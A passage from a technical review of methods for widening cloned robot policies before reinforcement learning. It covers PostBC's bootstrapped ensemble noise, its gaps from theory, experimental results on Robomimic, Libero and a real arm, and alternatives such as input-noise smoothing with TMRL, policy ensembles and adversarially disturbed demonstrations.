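This small amount of noise has a large effect on $\gamma$. A clone whose centre is off by even a millimetre has $\gamma = 0$, just like the clone whose bell curve was slightly too narrow. Widening the curve prevents that. Let $d$ be the error in the centre and $\tau^2 = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+T)$ the added variance. The smallest ratio between the two densities is then

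$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\; e^{-d^2/(2\tau^2)}.$$

After ten recordings, a typical error of 0.31 cm in the centre gives $\gamma = 0.58$, and twice that error gives 0.13. For a movement with seven coordinates, each off by the typical amount, $\gamma$ would be about 0.02. The method therefore provides the property required by the definition when the demonstrator's actions follow a single bell curve.

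The formula for $\tau^2$ works only when many recordings share a state. To extend it, Wagenmaker and colleagues adapt a result by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who showed how to draw from the posterior of a linear model by solving a randomly disturbed regression. Add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each recorded action to get $\tilde a_t$, draw a random guess $\tilde\mu$ from the prior, and find the $\mu$ that minimises

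$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\mu - \tilde a_t\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\mu - \tilde\mu\|^2.$$

The solution is $(\sum_t \tilde a_t + \sigma^2\tilde\mu)/(T+\sigma^2)$. The noise in the actions contributes $T\sigma^2$ to the variance of the numerator, and the random guess contributes $\sigma^4$. Dividing their sum by $(T+\sigma^2)^2$ gives the solution a variance of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+T)$, which is exactly the posterior variance. The spread of the solutions over many repetitions therefore measures the uncertainty about $\mu$. A neural network that predicts an action from a state can replace the single number $\mu$.

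The practical version of PostBC has four steps:

1. Build $K$ new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing recordings from it at random with replacement. This is the *bootstrap*. With ten demonstrations, each new dataset leaves out any given one with probability 35% and contains some of the others more than once.
2. Train one network on each dataset to predict the demonstrator's action, using squared error. The $K$ networks form an *ensemble*.
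3. In each recorded state $s$, compute the covariance of the $K$ predictions, $\mathrm{cov}(s)$. It is large where the networks disagree.
4. Train a diffusion policy on the original recordings in the usual way, but each time a recorded pair $(s,a)$ comes up, replace the action with $a + \rho\,w$, where $w$ is fresh noise with covariance $\mathrm{cov}(s)$ and $\rho$ is a weight that the developer sets.

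A diffusion policy that fits these disturbed actions well will produce the wider distribution by itself, so the robot doesn't need the ensemble when it runs. Every step is supervised learning. Each network in the ensemble represents one sample of the demonstrator's centre, so it outputs a single action instead of a distribution and is usually quicker to train than a diffusion policy.

Wagenmaker and colleagues used 10 networks for the real arm, 5 for Libero (a set of simulated household tasks) and 10 or 100 for Robomimic, so the total training compute varied. On the real arm, they trained each network for 300 passes through the data and the final policy for 800. In one Robomimic setting with five demonstrations, they trained 100 networks for 10,000 passes each and the policy for 3,000. They usually found $\rho = 1$ satisfactory, although the values in their experiments range from 0.25 to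 4.

A full covariance matrix preserves correlations between coordinates. If half the networks predict "left and up" and half "right and down", the noise follows that diagonal and doesn't produce "left and down". But the predictions of five networks can vary in at most four independent directions. Libero's policy outputs four movements at a time, each with several coordinates, so most directions get no noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues used the full matrix for their Libero runs with DSRL. For best-of-N, they estimated each coordinate's variance separately, which adds noise to every coordinate where the predictions differ but loses the correlations.

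### Where the practical method departs from the theory

In a 99-step rollout, the theoretical mixture takes about one action from the posterior policy and the rest from the clone. The practical method adds noise to every training action, and $\rho$ changes the size of the noise rather than its frequency. Small deviations at every step carry different risks from occasional large ones. They may be harmless when the arm is moving through open space but cause failure when it is inserting a plug. Noise drawn independently at each step can also make movement incoherent over time. The theorem on average return doesn't cover the practical method, so robot experiments are needed to tell whether it performs as well as the clone.

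A more serious difference is that PostBC's noise may not vary an action in a dimension where all the demonstrations are identical. In the ten corn demonstrations, the corn is always in the same place and the gripper's tilt is always zero. The middle grasp is at 0 cm and the end grasp is at 5 cm. A network trained on a resampled dataset predicts that dataset's average position, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7 cm across many such datasets. PostBC therefore shifts the recorded grasps by about a centimetre along the corn. But the tilt is zero in every resampled dataset, so networks that fit their data all predict zero tilt, and the noise contains no tilt.

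The tabular version of PostBC gave this tilted grasp a probability of 8%. The practical version would give it almost none, even though the operator uses it one time in ten, because it widens the policy around recorded actions. That can correct a slightly wrong aim, but it has no clear way to restore a whole strategy missing from the recordings. Even if the operator used the tilted grasp when the corn was elsewhere on the table, action noise would not transfer it to this position, though the input noise that Hong and colleagues add could in principle.

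The difference arises from the switch to resampling. Adding noise of a fixed size to every recorded action, as in the exact Gaussian case, would produce some disagreement about tilt even if tilt never varied in the recordings. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried that and found that resampling usually worked better. Resampling produces no disagreement in a coordinate that never varies in the data, which is desirable if the operator never tilts the gripper, but not if ten runs were too few to show the tilting.

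Osband and colleagues had already identified this weakness of the bootstrap, which has "no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data". They point out that if an agent has seen only zero rewards, every member of the ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving the agent no reason to explore. They therefore add a fixed, randomly chosen network to each member and train only the other part, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then agree near the data but differ far from it, because their fixed networks differ. The random guess $\tilde\mu$ has the same function in the Gaussian case, but PostBC's practical algorithm omits it.

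*Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) mentions a partial answer, which is that variation in the networks' random starting weights acts as a form of prior. This variation may produce some disagreement in PostBC's ensemble, but nobody chose the amount of variation to represent beliefs about demonstrators.

Restoring the random prior wouldn't be enough to bring back the tilted grasp, because PostBC measures disagreement only at recorded states, and Osband and colleagues expect ensemble members with enough capacity and training to agree at the observed data. The table formula still gives some uncertainty about a state after ten visits because it accounts for other actions the demonstrator might take there, whereas a squared-error network estimates only the average action.

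### What the ensemble's disagreement measures

At a recorded state, disagreement within the ensemble reflects how much the prediction depends on that recording, because some networks trained on it and some didn't. If the networks without it predict nearly the same action from similar recordings, disagreement is low. Disagreement is therefore a sensible indication of how well the data determine the average action.

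Wagenmaker and colleagues resampled whole demonstrations for Robomimic and individual state-action pairs for Libero. The difference matters because consecutive camera images in a demonstration are nearly identical. A network trained without one image is usually still trained on the neighbouring images, which show the operator making the same choice. Resampling individual pairs should therefore tend to understate the uncertainty about that choice.

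*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) provides some theoretical support for the bootstrap. Jain and Bates measure uncertainty as the information that a new label would give about the model's parameters. They prove that, for classifiers, a bootstrap estimate of this quantity approaches the exact Bayesian value as the dataset grows. But the proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that enough data would determine its parameters. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that the result offers less support when data are scarce, which is when PostBC is supposed to help.

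Their experiments also separated the disagreement caused by resampling the data from that caused by randomness in training (the starting weights and the order of the examples). On four image and text tasks, resampling contributed about 0.2 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as training randomness. If the same holds for PostBC's networks, most of the noise comes from training randomness and would remain even if every network had seen identical demonstrations.

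Jain and Bates treat training randomness as part of the uncertainty rather than as a defect in the estimate, and find that it makes up most of their bootstrap estimate. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a less favourable conclusion about models large enough to memorise their training data. They analysed random-feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer is trained. Each member of their ensembles had different random features but the same data. The variance among the members equalled the expected squared difference between one such model and an infinitely wide version of it. It therefore measures how much the prediction would change with a bigger model, which generally differs from how much it would change with more data.

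Dern and colleagues study conditions closer to those of robot cloning, where a large network learns from a few dozen demonstrations by regression. Their result isn't conclusive, because random-feature models only approximate real networks and PostBC's members are trained on different data. But it does show that disagreement can be high for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator. The networks may disagree about a cluttered image because they are too small to interpret it reliably, even if the operator always does the same thing there. PostBC would then add noise where the clone was right. It would also add no noise where an action was missing if all the networks confidently predicted the one grasp in their data.

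Chew Chia and colleagues' truck-unloading program could serve as a demonstrator with known action probabilities, which would allow a direct test of PostBC. Comparing the program's choices in each state with the ensemble's disagreement would show whether PostBC adds noise in the states where the clone has dropped actions, and whether the noise is large enough to produce those actions.

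## What did experiments on robots find?

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested PostBC in two simulators and on a real WidowX arm. They compared it with ordinary behaviour cloning (BC) before any practice, and again after best-of-N sampling or RL finetuning.

In the Robomimic simulator, each policy learns one task from human demonstrations: Lift (pick up a cube), Can (move a drinks can into a bin) or Square (fit a square nut over a peg). In Libero, one policy learns 16 kitchen tasks from camera images and written instructions, then practises tasks one at a time. The only feedback during practice is whether a run succeeded.

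| | Robomimic (Lift, Can, Square) | Libero | WidowX arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for best-of-N | 20, 300, 300 | 25 per task | 10 |
| Demonstrations for RL finetuning | 5, 10, 30 | 25 per task | not tested |
| Policies trained per method | 5 | 2 for best-of-N, 3 for RL | 1 |
| Test runs per policy | 200 | 100 | 20 per task |

Most of the datasets were deliberately small, so that the cloned policies would have room to improve. The results therefore mostly concern scarce data, where PostBC should help most.

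They also compared PostBC with two other methods. The first adds noise of the same size to every recorded action, whereas PostBC adds more noise in states where its ensemble disagrees, so this comparison shows whether it matters where the noise is added. The second, ValueDICE, trains a policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator instead of predicting each action. They ran ValueDICE only on Robomimic.

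### Best-of-N sampling in simulation

Before finetuning, PostBC performed about as well as BC. After 2,000 practice rollouts on each task, best-of-N sampling worked better with PostBC on every benchmark, by 2 to 27 percentage points:

| Success rate (%) | BC before | Uniform noise before | PostBC before | BC after | Uniform noise after | PostBC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
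| Can | 43.1 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square | 17.9 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

The difference is largest on Libero, where best-of-N added 14 points to BC's success rate and 40 to PostBC's. BC did worse even with twice as many rollouts per task, reaching 36.3% after 2,000 while PostBC reached 55.1% after 1,000. Adding uniform noise closed 11 points of the 27-point gap between BC and PostBC, so simply widening the policy's range of actions helps. The other 16 points presumably come from adding the noise in the right states.

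The Libero averages cover many tasks but only two trained policies per method, so each 95% confidence interval extends almost 13 standard errors to either side of the average. Even so, the intervals for BC (about 33% to 40%) and PostBC (47% to 80%) don't overlap. The evidence that PostBC outperforms uniform noise is much weaker, because the interval for uniform noise runs from 12% to 83%. PostBC led in all three kitchen scenes, however.

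After 2,000 rollouts on Robomimic, PostBC scored 5 points higher than uniform noise on Lift, 2 points higher on Can and 3 points higher on Square. Each difference is about one standard error or less, so chance could easily explain it. After 1,000 rollouts, PostBC was well ahead on Lift (74.2% against 61.5%), but uniform noise was ahead on Can (77.9% against 75.0%). The best-of-N evidence for adapting the noise to each state therefore comes mainly from Libero.

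ValueDICE performed far worse than the other methods throughout. Before finetuning, it succeeded in 25.5% of runs on Lift, 14.2% on Can and 5.7% on Square, and best-of-N raised these rates to only 47.6%, 41.8% and 8.3%. Because the policy started so low, its results provide little evidence about whether coverage helps.

### Finetuning with DSRL and DPPO

With DSRL, which chooses the diffusion policy's starting vector, PostBC clearly outperformed BC and uniform noise on Square. Its gains on Lift and Can were modest, though it needed about half as many samples as BC to reach a 75% success rate. With DPPO, which changes the policy's weights, PostBC also needed about half as many samples as BC to reach 75% on Square.

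On these tasks, the ordinary clone could improve too, but more slowly, as would be expected if it gave useful actions a low probability instead of none. The DPPO result also shows that a wider starting policy can help an algorithm that is free to move away from it.

The contrast was sharper on Libero. Wagenmaker and colleagues ran DSRL on seven tasks in one kitchen scene, where BC succeeded 11.4% of the time before finetuning and PostBC 12.3%. DSRL improved the PostBC policy efficiently but failed to improve either the BC policy or the uniform-noise policy. The success rates of BC and PostBC before finetuning were too similar to predict this difference.

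### When BC catches up

If PostBC helps because BC overfits a small dataset, PostBC's advantage should shrink as the dataset grows. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on Square by varying the number of demonstrations before DSRL finetuning. PostBC finetuned about equally well with every dataset size. BC and uniform noise did much worse with few demonstrations but matched PostBC with 50.

The result fits the theory, in which PostBC adds less noise as the data grow. The main Square experiment used 30 demonstrations, so PostBC's advantage there was equivalent to having at most 20 more. Whether that justifies training an ensemble depends on how hard it is to collect demonstrations.

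PostBC still finished almost 8 points ahead of BC on Can when the best-of-N policies learned from 300 demonstrations, so 50 demonstrations is not a general threshold. However, the best-of-N and DSRL experiments differ in more than the amount of data, because the best-of-N policies chose one movement at a time and the DSRL policies chose four.

### The real arm

For the real-robot test, the researchers trained one policy with BC and one with PostBC on the ten corn demonstrations. They then ran each policy for 100 practice attempts on that task and 100 on the banana task, which only required picking up the banana. A person reset the scene and labelled the result for every attempt.

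| Successes in 20 trials | BC before | BC after best-of-N | PostBC before | PostBC after best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Pick up banana | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

PostBC finished ahead on both tasks, but results from 20 trials can vary a lot by chance. If the two final policies were equally good, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be about 2.5% for corn and about 10% for the banana, by Fisher's exact test. Even a strong result would apply only to these two trained policies, because another BC policy trained on the same ten demonstrations might do better or worse.

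Part of PostBC's lead existed before best-of-N was applied. On the corn task, PostBC started ahead by 7 successes to 3 and finished eight ahead. The theory doesn't predict this initial lead, which could easily be due to chance. With best-of-N, PostBC gained four more successes than BC did on each task.

The researchers tried several values of N and several training lengths for the Q-function, and reported the best result for each method. Picking the best of several short tests inflates the score. For example, if a policy's true success rate were 50% under each of four settings, the best of its four 20-trial scores would average about 12 successes instead of 10. This should inflate both methods' scores, so it doesn't by itself explain PostBC's lead.

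Tuning could favour PostBC more in the simulations. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried the same RL settings with every pretraining method, but PostBC also has two settings that BC lacks, a noise weight and an ensemble size. On Lift and Square, they used a noise weight of 1 for the tests with 1,000 rollouts and 2 for those with 2,000. PostBC's improvement between those tests may therefore be due partly to the change of policy and partly to the extra rollouts.

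Experiments using DSRL on Lift varied the ensemble size and the noise weight. An ensemble of 100 networks worked best, but results changed little unless the ensemble was very small or very large. Results were also fairly stable across moderate noise weights, but too much noise lowered success both before and after finetuning.

### Collecting experience or choosing actions?

A wider policy could try more actions during practice, which would give the Q-function better data. It could also propose a wider range of actions later, when the Q-function is used to choose among them. DSRL and DPPO use the same policy for both steps, but best-of-N sampling can use one policy to collect the practice rollouts and another to propose the candidates.

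Wagenmaker and colleagues tried all four combinations on Lift with 2,000 practice rollouts:

| Success rate (%) | BC proposes the actions | PostBC proposes the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function trained on BC rollouts | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| Q-function trained on PostBC rollouts | 29.4 | 81.3 |

When BC collected the experience, success was almost 15 points higher with PostBC proposing the actions than with BC proposing them. Which policy had collected the experience made no measurable difference when PostBC proposed the actions, but PostBC's rollouts hurt performance when BC proposed them. The benefit on this task therefore came from the range of actions available for selection, as Wagenmaker and colleagues also conclude.

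That result qualifies one of the paper's arguments for PostBC, that a wider policy collects more varied and informative experience. If this had been the main benefit on Lift, the Q-function trained on PostBC's rollouts should have been the better one.

The result also differs from the three-action proof, in which a learner that has only seen level grasps can't determine which tilted grasp works. On Lift, a Q-function trained on BC's rollouts could choose well among PostBC's actions, probably because those actions were similar enough to BC's for the network to evaluate them. PostBC may therefore have supplied better variations of a movement BC already made, rather than a strategy it lacked.

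A simple model shows why more variation can help even when the Q-function is inaccurate. Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the Q-function's errors follow an independent one with standard deviation $e$. On average, the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is then better than a typical candidate by

$$m_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, or about 2.1 for 32 draws. If $e$ is much larger than $s$, doubling $s$ makes the gain almost four times as large. When the candidates are nearly identical, by contrast, the errors decide which one wins.

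The Q-functions on Lift made serious errors. Even a Q-function that ranked actions at random should have left BC at its original success rate of 71.0%, because choosing a candidate at random is the same as drawing a single action from the policy. Yet best-of-N lowered the rate to 59.4% after 1,000 rollouts. The drop to 68.1% after 2,000 rollouts could be chance, but the drop to 29.4% with PostBC's rollouts is too large to be chance, so the Q-function in that case must have systematically rated worse actions higher.

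It isn't clear why. PostBC's rollouts may have visited different states from those BC reaches, which would make the Q-function's estimates for BC's actions unreliable. The researchers also tuned the Q-learning algorithm separately for each method. One setting, which controls how optimistic the value estimates are, was 0.5 for BC and 0.7 for PostBC. The Q-functions in the two rows of the table may therefore differ because of the tuning as well as the experience they learned from.

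One task isn't enough to settle the question, and Lift is particularly easy. BC already succeeded in 71% of runs, so its rollouts gave the Q-function many successes to learn from. If BC almost never succeeded on a task, its rollouts might contain no useful signal, and a wider policy could matter much more during practice. The same test would be more informative on the Libero tasks, where BC's starting success rate averaged 22%.

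None of these experiments measures $\gamma$, since the operators' true frequencies are unknown. Wagenmaker and colleagues come closest, with maps of where each policy moves in Libero. In a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, PostBC covered the widest area around the bowl, which is the hardest part of the task to get right. The policy with uniform noise also interacted with an irrelevant plate. The maps show that PostBC spreads its behaviour in useful places, but not whether it recovered the operator's own actions or found useful ones that the operator never took.

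### Comparing ordinary clones with different coverage

*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) studied coverage another way, by comparing saved copies, or checkpoints, from a single BC training run. It used tasks from MimicGen, another robot simulator, and measured success@K (success in at least one of $K$ attempts). As training continued, success@1 kept rising or levelled off, but success@K for larger $K$ peaked earlier and then fell.

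A policy's average success rate can rise while its success@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, falls. This happens when the policy improves on easy starting positions and gets worse on hard ones. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 10% from another. Its average success rate is 30%, and its success@10 is about 83%. If further training changes the two rates to 65% and zero, the average rises to 32.5% but success@10 drops to 50%. Sun and colleagues observed this pattern when they ran each checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starting positions. Late in training, more positions had many successes, but more also had none.

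They then compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had similar success@1 but higher success@K. With Sun and Song's RL method, which learns small corrections to a frozen policy, the earlier checkpoint was the better starting point on all five tasks, with either 200 or 500 demonstrations. With OGPO, which updates the whole policy, the earlier checkpoint did better on four of the five.

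Sun and colleagues trained two Q-functions, one on rollouts from an earlier checkpoint and one on rollouts from the final checkpoint, and included the original demonstrations in the training data for both. They had both Q-functions rank the same eight candidate actions, then ran the simulator 16 times from each candidate to find the true ranking. On a threading task, the Q-function from the earlier checkpoint ordered 53.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 52.1% for the one from the final checkpoint. On a task of putting away a mug, the figures were 58.9% and 54.7%.

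Collecting experience with the broader policy therefore helped a little, unlike on Lift. But all four Q-functions evaluated individual actions poorly, given that guessing would get 50% of pairs right. This supports the suspicion that value errors limit best-of-N on robots as much as missing actions do.

Broader experience also helped without a Q-function. Sun and colleagues trained new clones on the demonstrations plus successful rollouts from either the earlier or the final checkpoint. On threading, the success rate was 37.1% with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts and 32.1% with the final checkpoint's. On the mug task, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. A policy that succeeds from more starting positions gives the next policy more varied examples to copy.

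These comparisons support a link between coverage and later improvement, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. An earlier checkpoint has also overfitted less, which could help RL in other ways. More coverage also isn't always better. When Sun and colleagues started RL from a much earlier checkpoint, with higher success@K but lower success@1, it overtook the others only on some tasks, and only after a lot of practice.

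### Tests of PostBC by other groups

Sun and colleagues also trained PostBC on five MimicGen tasks, with 200 demonstrations each. Late in training, its success@10 stayed higher than that of ordinary BC, which supports the claim that PostBC widens what a policy can achieve over repeated attempts. But it lowered success@1 on some tasks, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues had found no measurable loss in performance.

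Sun and colleagues suggest that a disturbed action may no longer suit the camera image paired with it. The amount of noise may also explain the difference. Sun and colleagues used a noise weight of 2, twice the value that Wagenmaker and colleagues usually found satisfactory, and too large a weight had already lowered performance on Lift. They did not finetune their PostBC policies with RL, so it is unknown whether the wider range of actions would have improved RL enough to make up for the lower starting success.

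Hong and colleagues did run RL from PostBC, with less encouraging results. They chose two simulated tasks outside the training data and trained five times on each. In one, a policy trained in a maze had to reach a goal in a larger maze. In the other, a robot arm had to handle a cube from starting positions that the demonstrations didn't include. PostBC followed by DSRL performed about the same as BC followed by DSRL, which reached roughly 90% success in the maze and almost zero with the cube. Before RL, neither BC nor PostBC ever succeeded with the cube, however many attempts they had.

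The researchers blame the step-by-step noise, which can make a robot dither instead of trying a different plan. PostBC also estimates its uncertainty only at recorded states, so it has no direct way to set how much its actions should vary in new ones.

In the banana test on the real arm, PostBC did well without any banana demonstrations. The ordinary clone could also pick up the banana, in 2 of 20 trials, and best-of-N raised that to 10. The corn demonstrations had evidently taught both policies movements that worked on a banana. With the cube, neither policy had a working movement to build on.

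## What else can widen the actions a cloned policy tries?

PostBC varies the recorded actions, which is little help when a robot needs a different movement altogether, as it did with the cube. Hong and colleagues designed a method for that case, which adds noise to the policy's observations so that it uses whole movements from similar situations. Other groups change the number of policies that practise, how people record demonstrations, when training stops or how RL explores.

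### Adding noise to the policy's inputs

Let the *context* $c$ be everything the policy receives, such as camera images, the position of a goal or a written instruction. In context-smoothed pretraining, the network sees a noisy version $\tilde c$ and still has to predict the recorded action:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(c,a)\sim\mathfrak{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\ \tilde c\sim q_\sigma(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\ell(\theta;\,a,\tilde c,\sigma)\big].$$

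Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, which is drawn at random for each training example and given to the network as an input. The distribution of noisy contexts is $q_\sigma$, and $\ell$ is the usual diffusion-policy loss.

Suppose the corn lay in a slightly different place in each of the ten demonstrations. An ordinary clone can memorise the grasp used at each place. If the noise is larger than the gaps between the places, the network can't distinguish the recordings, so the best it can do is mix the grasps in the proportion demonstrated, seven middle to three end. At the highest noise level the context carries no information, and the policy draws from every movement in the dataset. At zero noise it behaves like an ordinary clone, and the same network learns all the levels in between.

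Input noise could lead the cloned policy to try a tilted grasp on one side of the table when demonstrators used it only on the other, but no amount of noise will make the policy try a grasp that nobody recorded.

Hong and colleagues prove that noise makes the policy's behaviour in different contexts more alike. They measure the *overlap* of two action distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. (It is one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions.) If $p_\sigma(\cdot\mid c)$ is a policy averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in its context, then

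$$\mathrm{Ov}\big(p_\sigma(\cdot\mid c),\,p_\sigma(\cdot\mid c')\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|w\|}{\sigma}\,\|c-c'\|,$$

where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector with as many coordinates as the context. More noise raises the bound, and nearby contexts share more than distant ones.

For two corn positions 1 cm apart on a flat table, noise of 5 cm guarantees an overlap of at least 75%. The bound weakens as the context gains dimensions. If the context is a list of 1,000 numbers, $\mathbb{E}\|w\|$ is about 32, and the theorem guarantees no overlap unless the noise exceeds 32 times the distance between the two contexts. This weakness comes more from the proof than from the method, because comparing the two noise distributions directly gives an overlap of at least $1-0.4\,\|c-c'\|/\sigma$ in any number of dimensions, or 92% in the corn example.

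Greater overlap doesn't necessarily raise the coverage parameter $\gamma$, though Hong and colleagues write that it translates directly into a higher one. If the policy tilts the gripper 10% of the time in one context, its behaviour in another can overlap with that by 90% and never include a tilt. The theorem supports borrowing common movements between contexts but sets no minimum for $\gamma$.

### Letting RL choose the amount of noise

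The second stage, Timestep-Modulated Reinforcement Learning (TMRL), extends DSRL. A small steering policy still chooses the diffusion policy's starting vector, but it also chooses the noise level for each sequence of movements.

A maze shows why one fixed noise level would not be enough. Far from an unfamiliar goal, the noise-free policy led the agent further away, while the policy with no information about the goal sometimes headed in the right direction. Close to the goal, the noise-free policy was more useful. In another task, a real robot arm had to put a sausage in a pot, but the pretrained model nearly always reached for a carrot, so the steering policy learned to use a lot of noise while the arm was reaching. It used less once the arm held the sausage.

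For the cube task, the researchers deleted every recording in which the cube or its goal lay beyond a certain line, then set goals past that line. Before any RL, the context-smoothed policy, run at a fixed noise level, succeeded from some starting positions where BC and PostBC never did. In the maze, it had the highest success@K for every K. After RL, TMRL's success rate approached 100% on both tasks, about three times that of the best alternative on the cube and 14% better in the maze.

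TMRL's advantage was smaller on easy tasks. On a short Libero task, both TMRL and RLPD, a method that explores with random action noise, reached 100% success. On a longer one, only TMRL made real progress, because DSRL kept picking up the same object. In a simulated grasping test, a robot hand learned from demonstrations with three cans and then had to pick up a marker pen. TMRL's final success rate was 2.5 times DSRL's.

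On real robots, TMRL learned to put the sausage in the pot, put a toy shrimp in a drawer and press a button, each with near-perfect success after less than an hour of practice. DSRL failed to learn any of these tasks. Hong and colleagues say they did not run PostBC on the robots because it had performed like DSRL in simulation and would have required training an ensemble, relabelling the data and retraining the large model. The real-robot results therefore show an advantage only over an ordinary clone.

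The demonstrations cover none of these tasks. PostBC was built for an easier case, a familiar task with few demonstrations, and Hong and colleagues did not compare the methods on it.

Arithmetic supports their objection that PostBC's step-by-step noise makes a robot dither. If a gripper takes 50 steps of 1 mm, each in a random direction along a line, it typically ends up only about 7 mm from where it started, compared with 50 mm if every step goes the same way. The objection applies most strongly to the version they tested, whose ensemble predicted one step at a time. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained their Libero policies with noise correlated across four movements, which is still far fewer than the 50 steps in the sequences that TMRL borrowed in the maze and cube tasks.

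A borrowed movement that was safe in one scene may hit something in another. Hong and colleagues saw unsafe movements near the top of the noise range, so they capped the noise at 60% of the range on one arm and 10% on the other. They say TMRL needs a safety filter or a predictive model of the scene before anyone can rely on it, and that it needs too much practice for many useful tasks. It also requires retraining the base model, which took 20 hours on two processors for one arm and about three days on four for the other.

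### Practising with several policies

Sampling from several policies trained on the same data can also widen the range of actions. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) studied why a Q-function trained on stored data gave later RL little or no benefit on six simulated tasks. They suggest that narrow experience is part of the problem. Actions sampled from one policy clustered tightly, so the Q-function had almost no alternatives to compare. Actions from three policies trained on identical data spread much more widely.

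PostBC uses differences between policies to decide how much noise to add, whereas Dong and colleagues run all the policies. Their method, Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE), trains $N$ extra policies with different random seeds, architectures or subsets of the data. The base policy and the extra policies each perform some rollouts, and the pooled experience becomes the starting data for RL. Each rollout follows one policy from beginning to end, so its departures from the base policy can be consistent instead of varying randomly from step to step.

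IPE improved performance after finetuning by 26% on average compared with training the Q-function on stored data in the usual way. Dividing a fixed total number of rollouts among more policies generally improved results, and five policies worked best, so the variety of the experience mattered as well as the amount. However, each result averages only three training runs, and all the tasks were simulated.

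This differs from the earlier test on Lift, where experience from the wider policy did not help. In that test, training of the Q-function ended before the robot used it. Dong and colleagues kept training both the Q-function and the policy during RL, so the extra experience could have improved either one.

The method requires training the extra policies and running 20 to 200 additional rollouts per task. Like PostBC's ensemble, it has no clear way to restore an action missing from the recordings.

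### Disturbing the demonstrator

In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) change how demonstrations are recorded. One person operates the robot while another, the adversary, interferes by moving an object the robot has packed, blocking a placement or changing the goal. The operator has to carry on without restarting. If the adversary knocked the corn away in every run, 1,000 demonstrations would contain 1,000 recoveries, instead of the ten or so that come from occasional accidents.

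The researchers compare datasets by counting distinct transitions, such as "the cracker box moves from the large tray to the medium tray", and call this measure *connected behavioral coverage*. In a simulated packing task with four locations, ordinary demonstrations included three different transitions for that box, and disturbed demonstrations included seven. Across all objects, the ordinary demonstrations included 54 transitions and the disturbed ones 85, for the same number of hours. The measure describes a dataset instead of a policy, and it ignores how an object was moved, so two different grasps count as one transition.

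They then *midtrained* a pretrained robot model, which means training it further before any practice on a particular task. Each policy learned from about six hours of simulated demonstrations:

| Success rate before practice (%) | Ordinary demonstrations | PostBC on ordinary demonstrations | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 new packing tasks | 62.7 | 64.0 | 79.2 |
| 8 packing tasks from training | 42.8 | 43.0 | 55.5 |

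On three of the training tasks, the ordinary policy failed all 50 trials, while the policy trained on disturbed data succeeded in 4% to 18%. Training on disturbed data also gave better results on five real-robot tasks, with 6 to 19 successes in 20 trials, compared with 2 to 5 for ordinary training.

The comparison is only weak evidence against PostBC, which is designed to match ordinary cloning before reinforcement learning and to improve more during it. PostBC did match ordinary cloning here, but Kshitiz and colleagues did not report its performance after reinforcement learning, so whether it improves more on these tasks remains untested.

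They did let the other two policies practise on the five longest new tasks. Each policy ran until it had collected 50 successes, and trained on them as they came in. The policy trained on disturbed data needed an average of 160 rollouts per task, and its success rate rose from 57.6% to 73.2%. The ordinary policy needed 3,810 rollouts per task, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 52.0%. Two very hard tasks probably account for most of the difference in rollouts, since the ordinary policy had succeeded in only one of 50 trials on one of them and two of 50 on the other.

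Kshitiz and colleagues also estimate that the broader policy improved more from each success, but the uncertainty ranges for the two policies overlap heavily. There is better evidence that the broader policy needs fewer rollouts to collect successes. On a real packing task, it collected 20 successes in 28 rollouts, while the ordinary policy needed 82. The broader policy improved from 12 to 17 successes in 20 trials, a change that could be chance (p ≈ 0.16, Fisher's exact test). The ordinary policy stayed at four, and chance does not easily explain the gap between the two final policies.

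Disturbed data helps only when there is enough of it. With 39 minutes of demonstrations, the success rate on new tasks was 6.0% for disturbed data and 16.5% for ordinary data. With twice as much data, the rates were 43.2% and 26.8%. A small dataset may not cover both the normal task and many recoveries, which would be a problem in the situations that PostBC addresses.

The policy also needs a memory of its actions, because after a failed grasp the camera may show the same scene as before the attempt, although the operator now does something different. Giving the policy its last 120 actions raised success on the long new tasks from 41.6% to 57.6% with disturbed data, but only by about four points with ordinary data. Although the recording hours were equal, real disturbed demonstrations took more labour because each needed two people. In simulation, a program played the adversary.

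### Stopping earlier, or inventing recordings

Developers can sometimes get a broader policy by choosing a different checkpoint from a training run they have already done. As the comparison of checkpoints showed, long training can make a policy more reliable while reducing its success@K. Sun and colleagues propose a way to pick a better checkpoint without running the robot.

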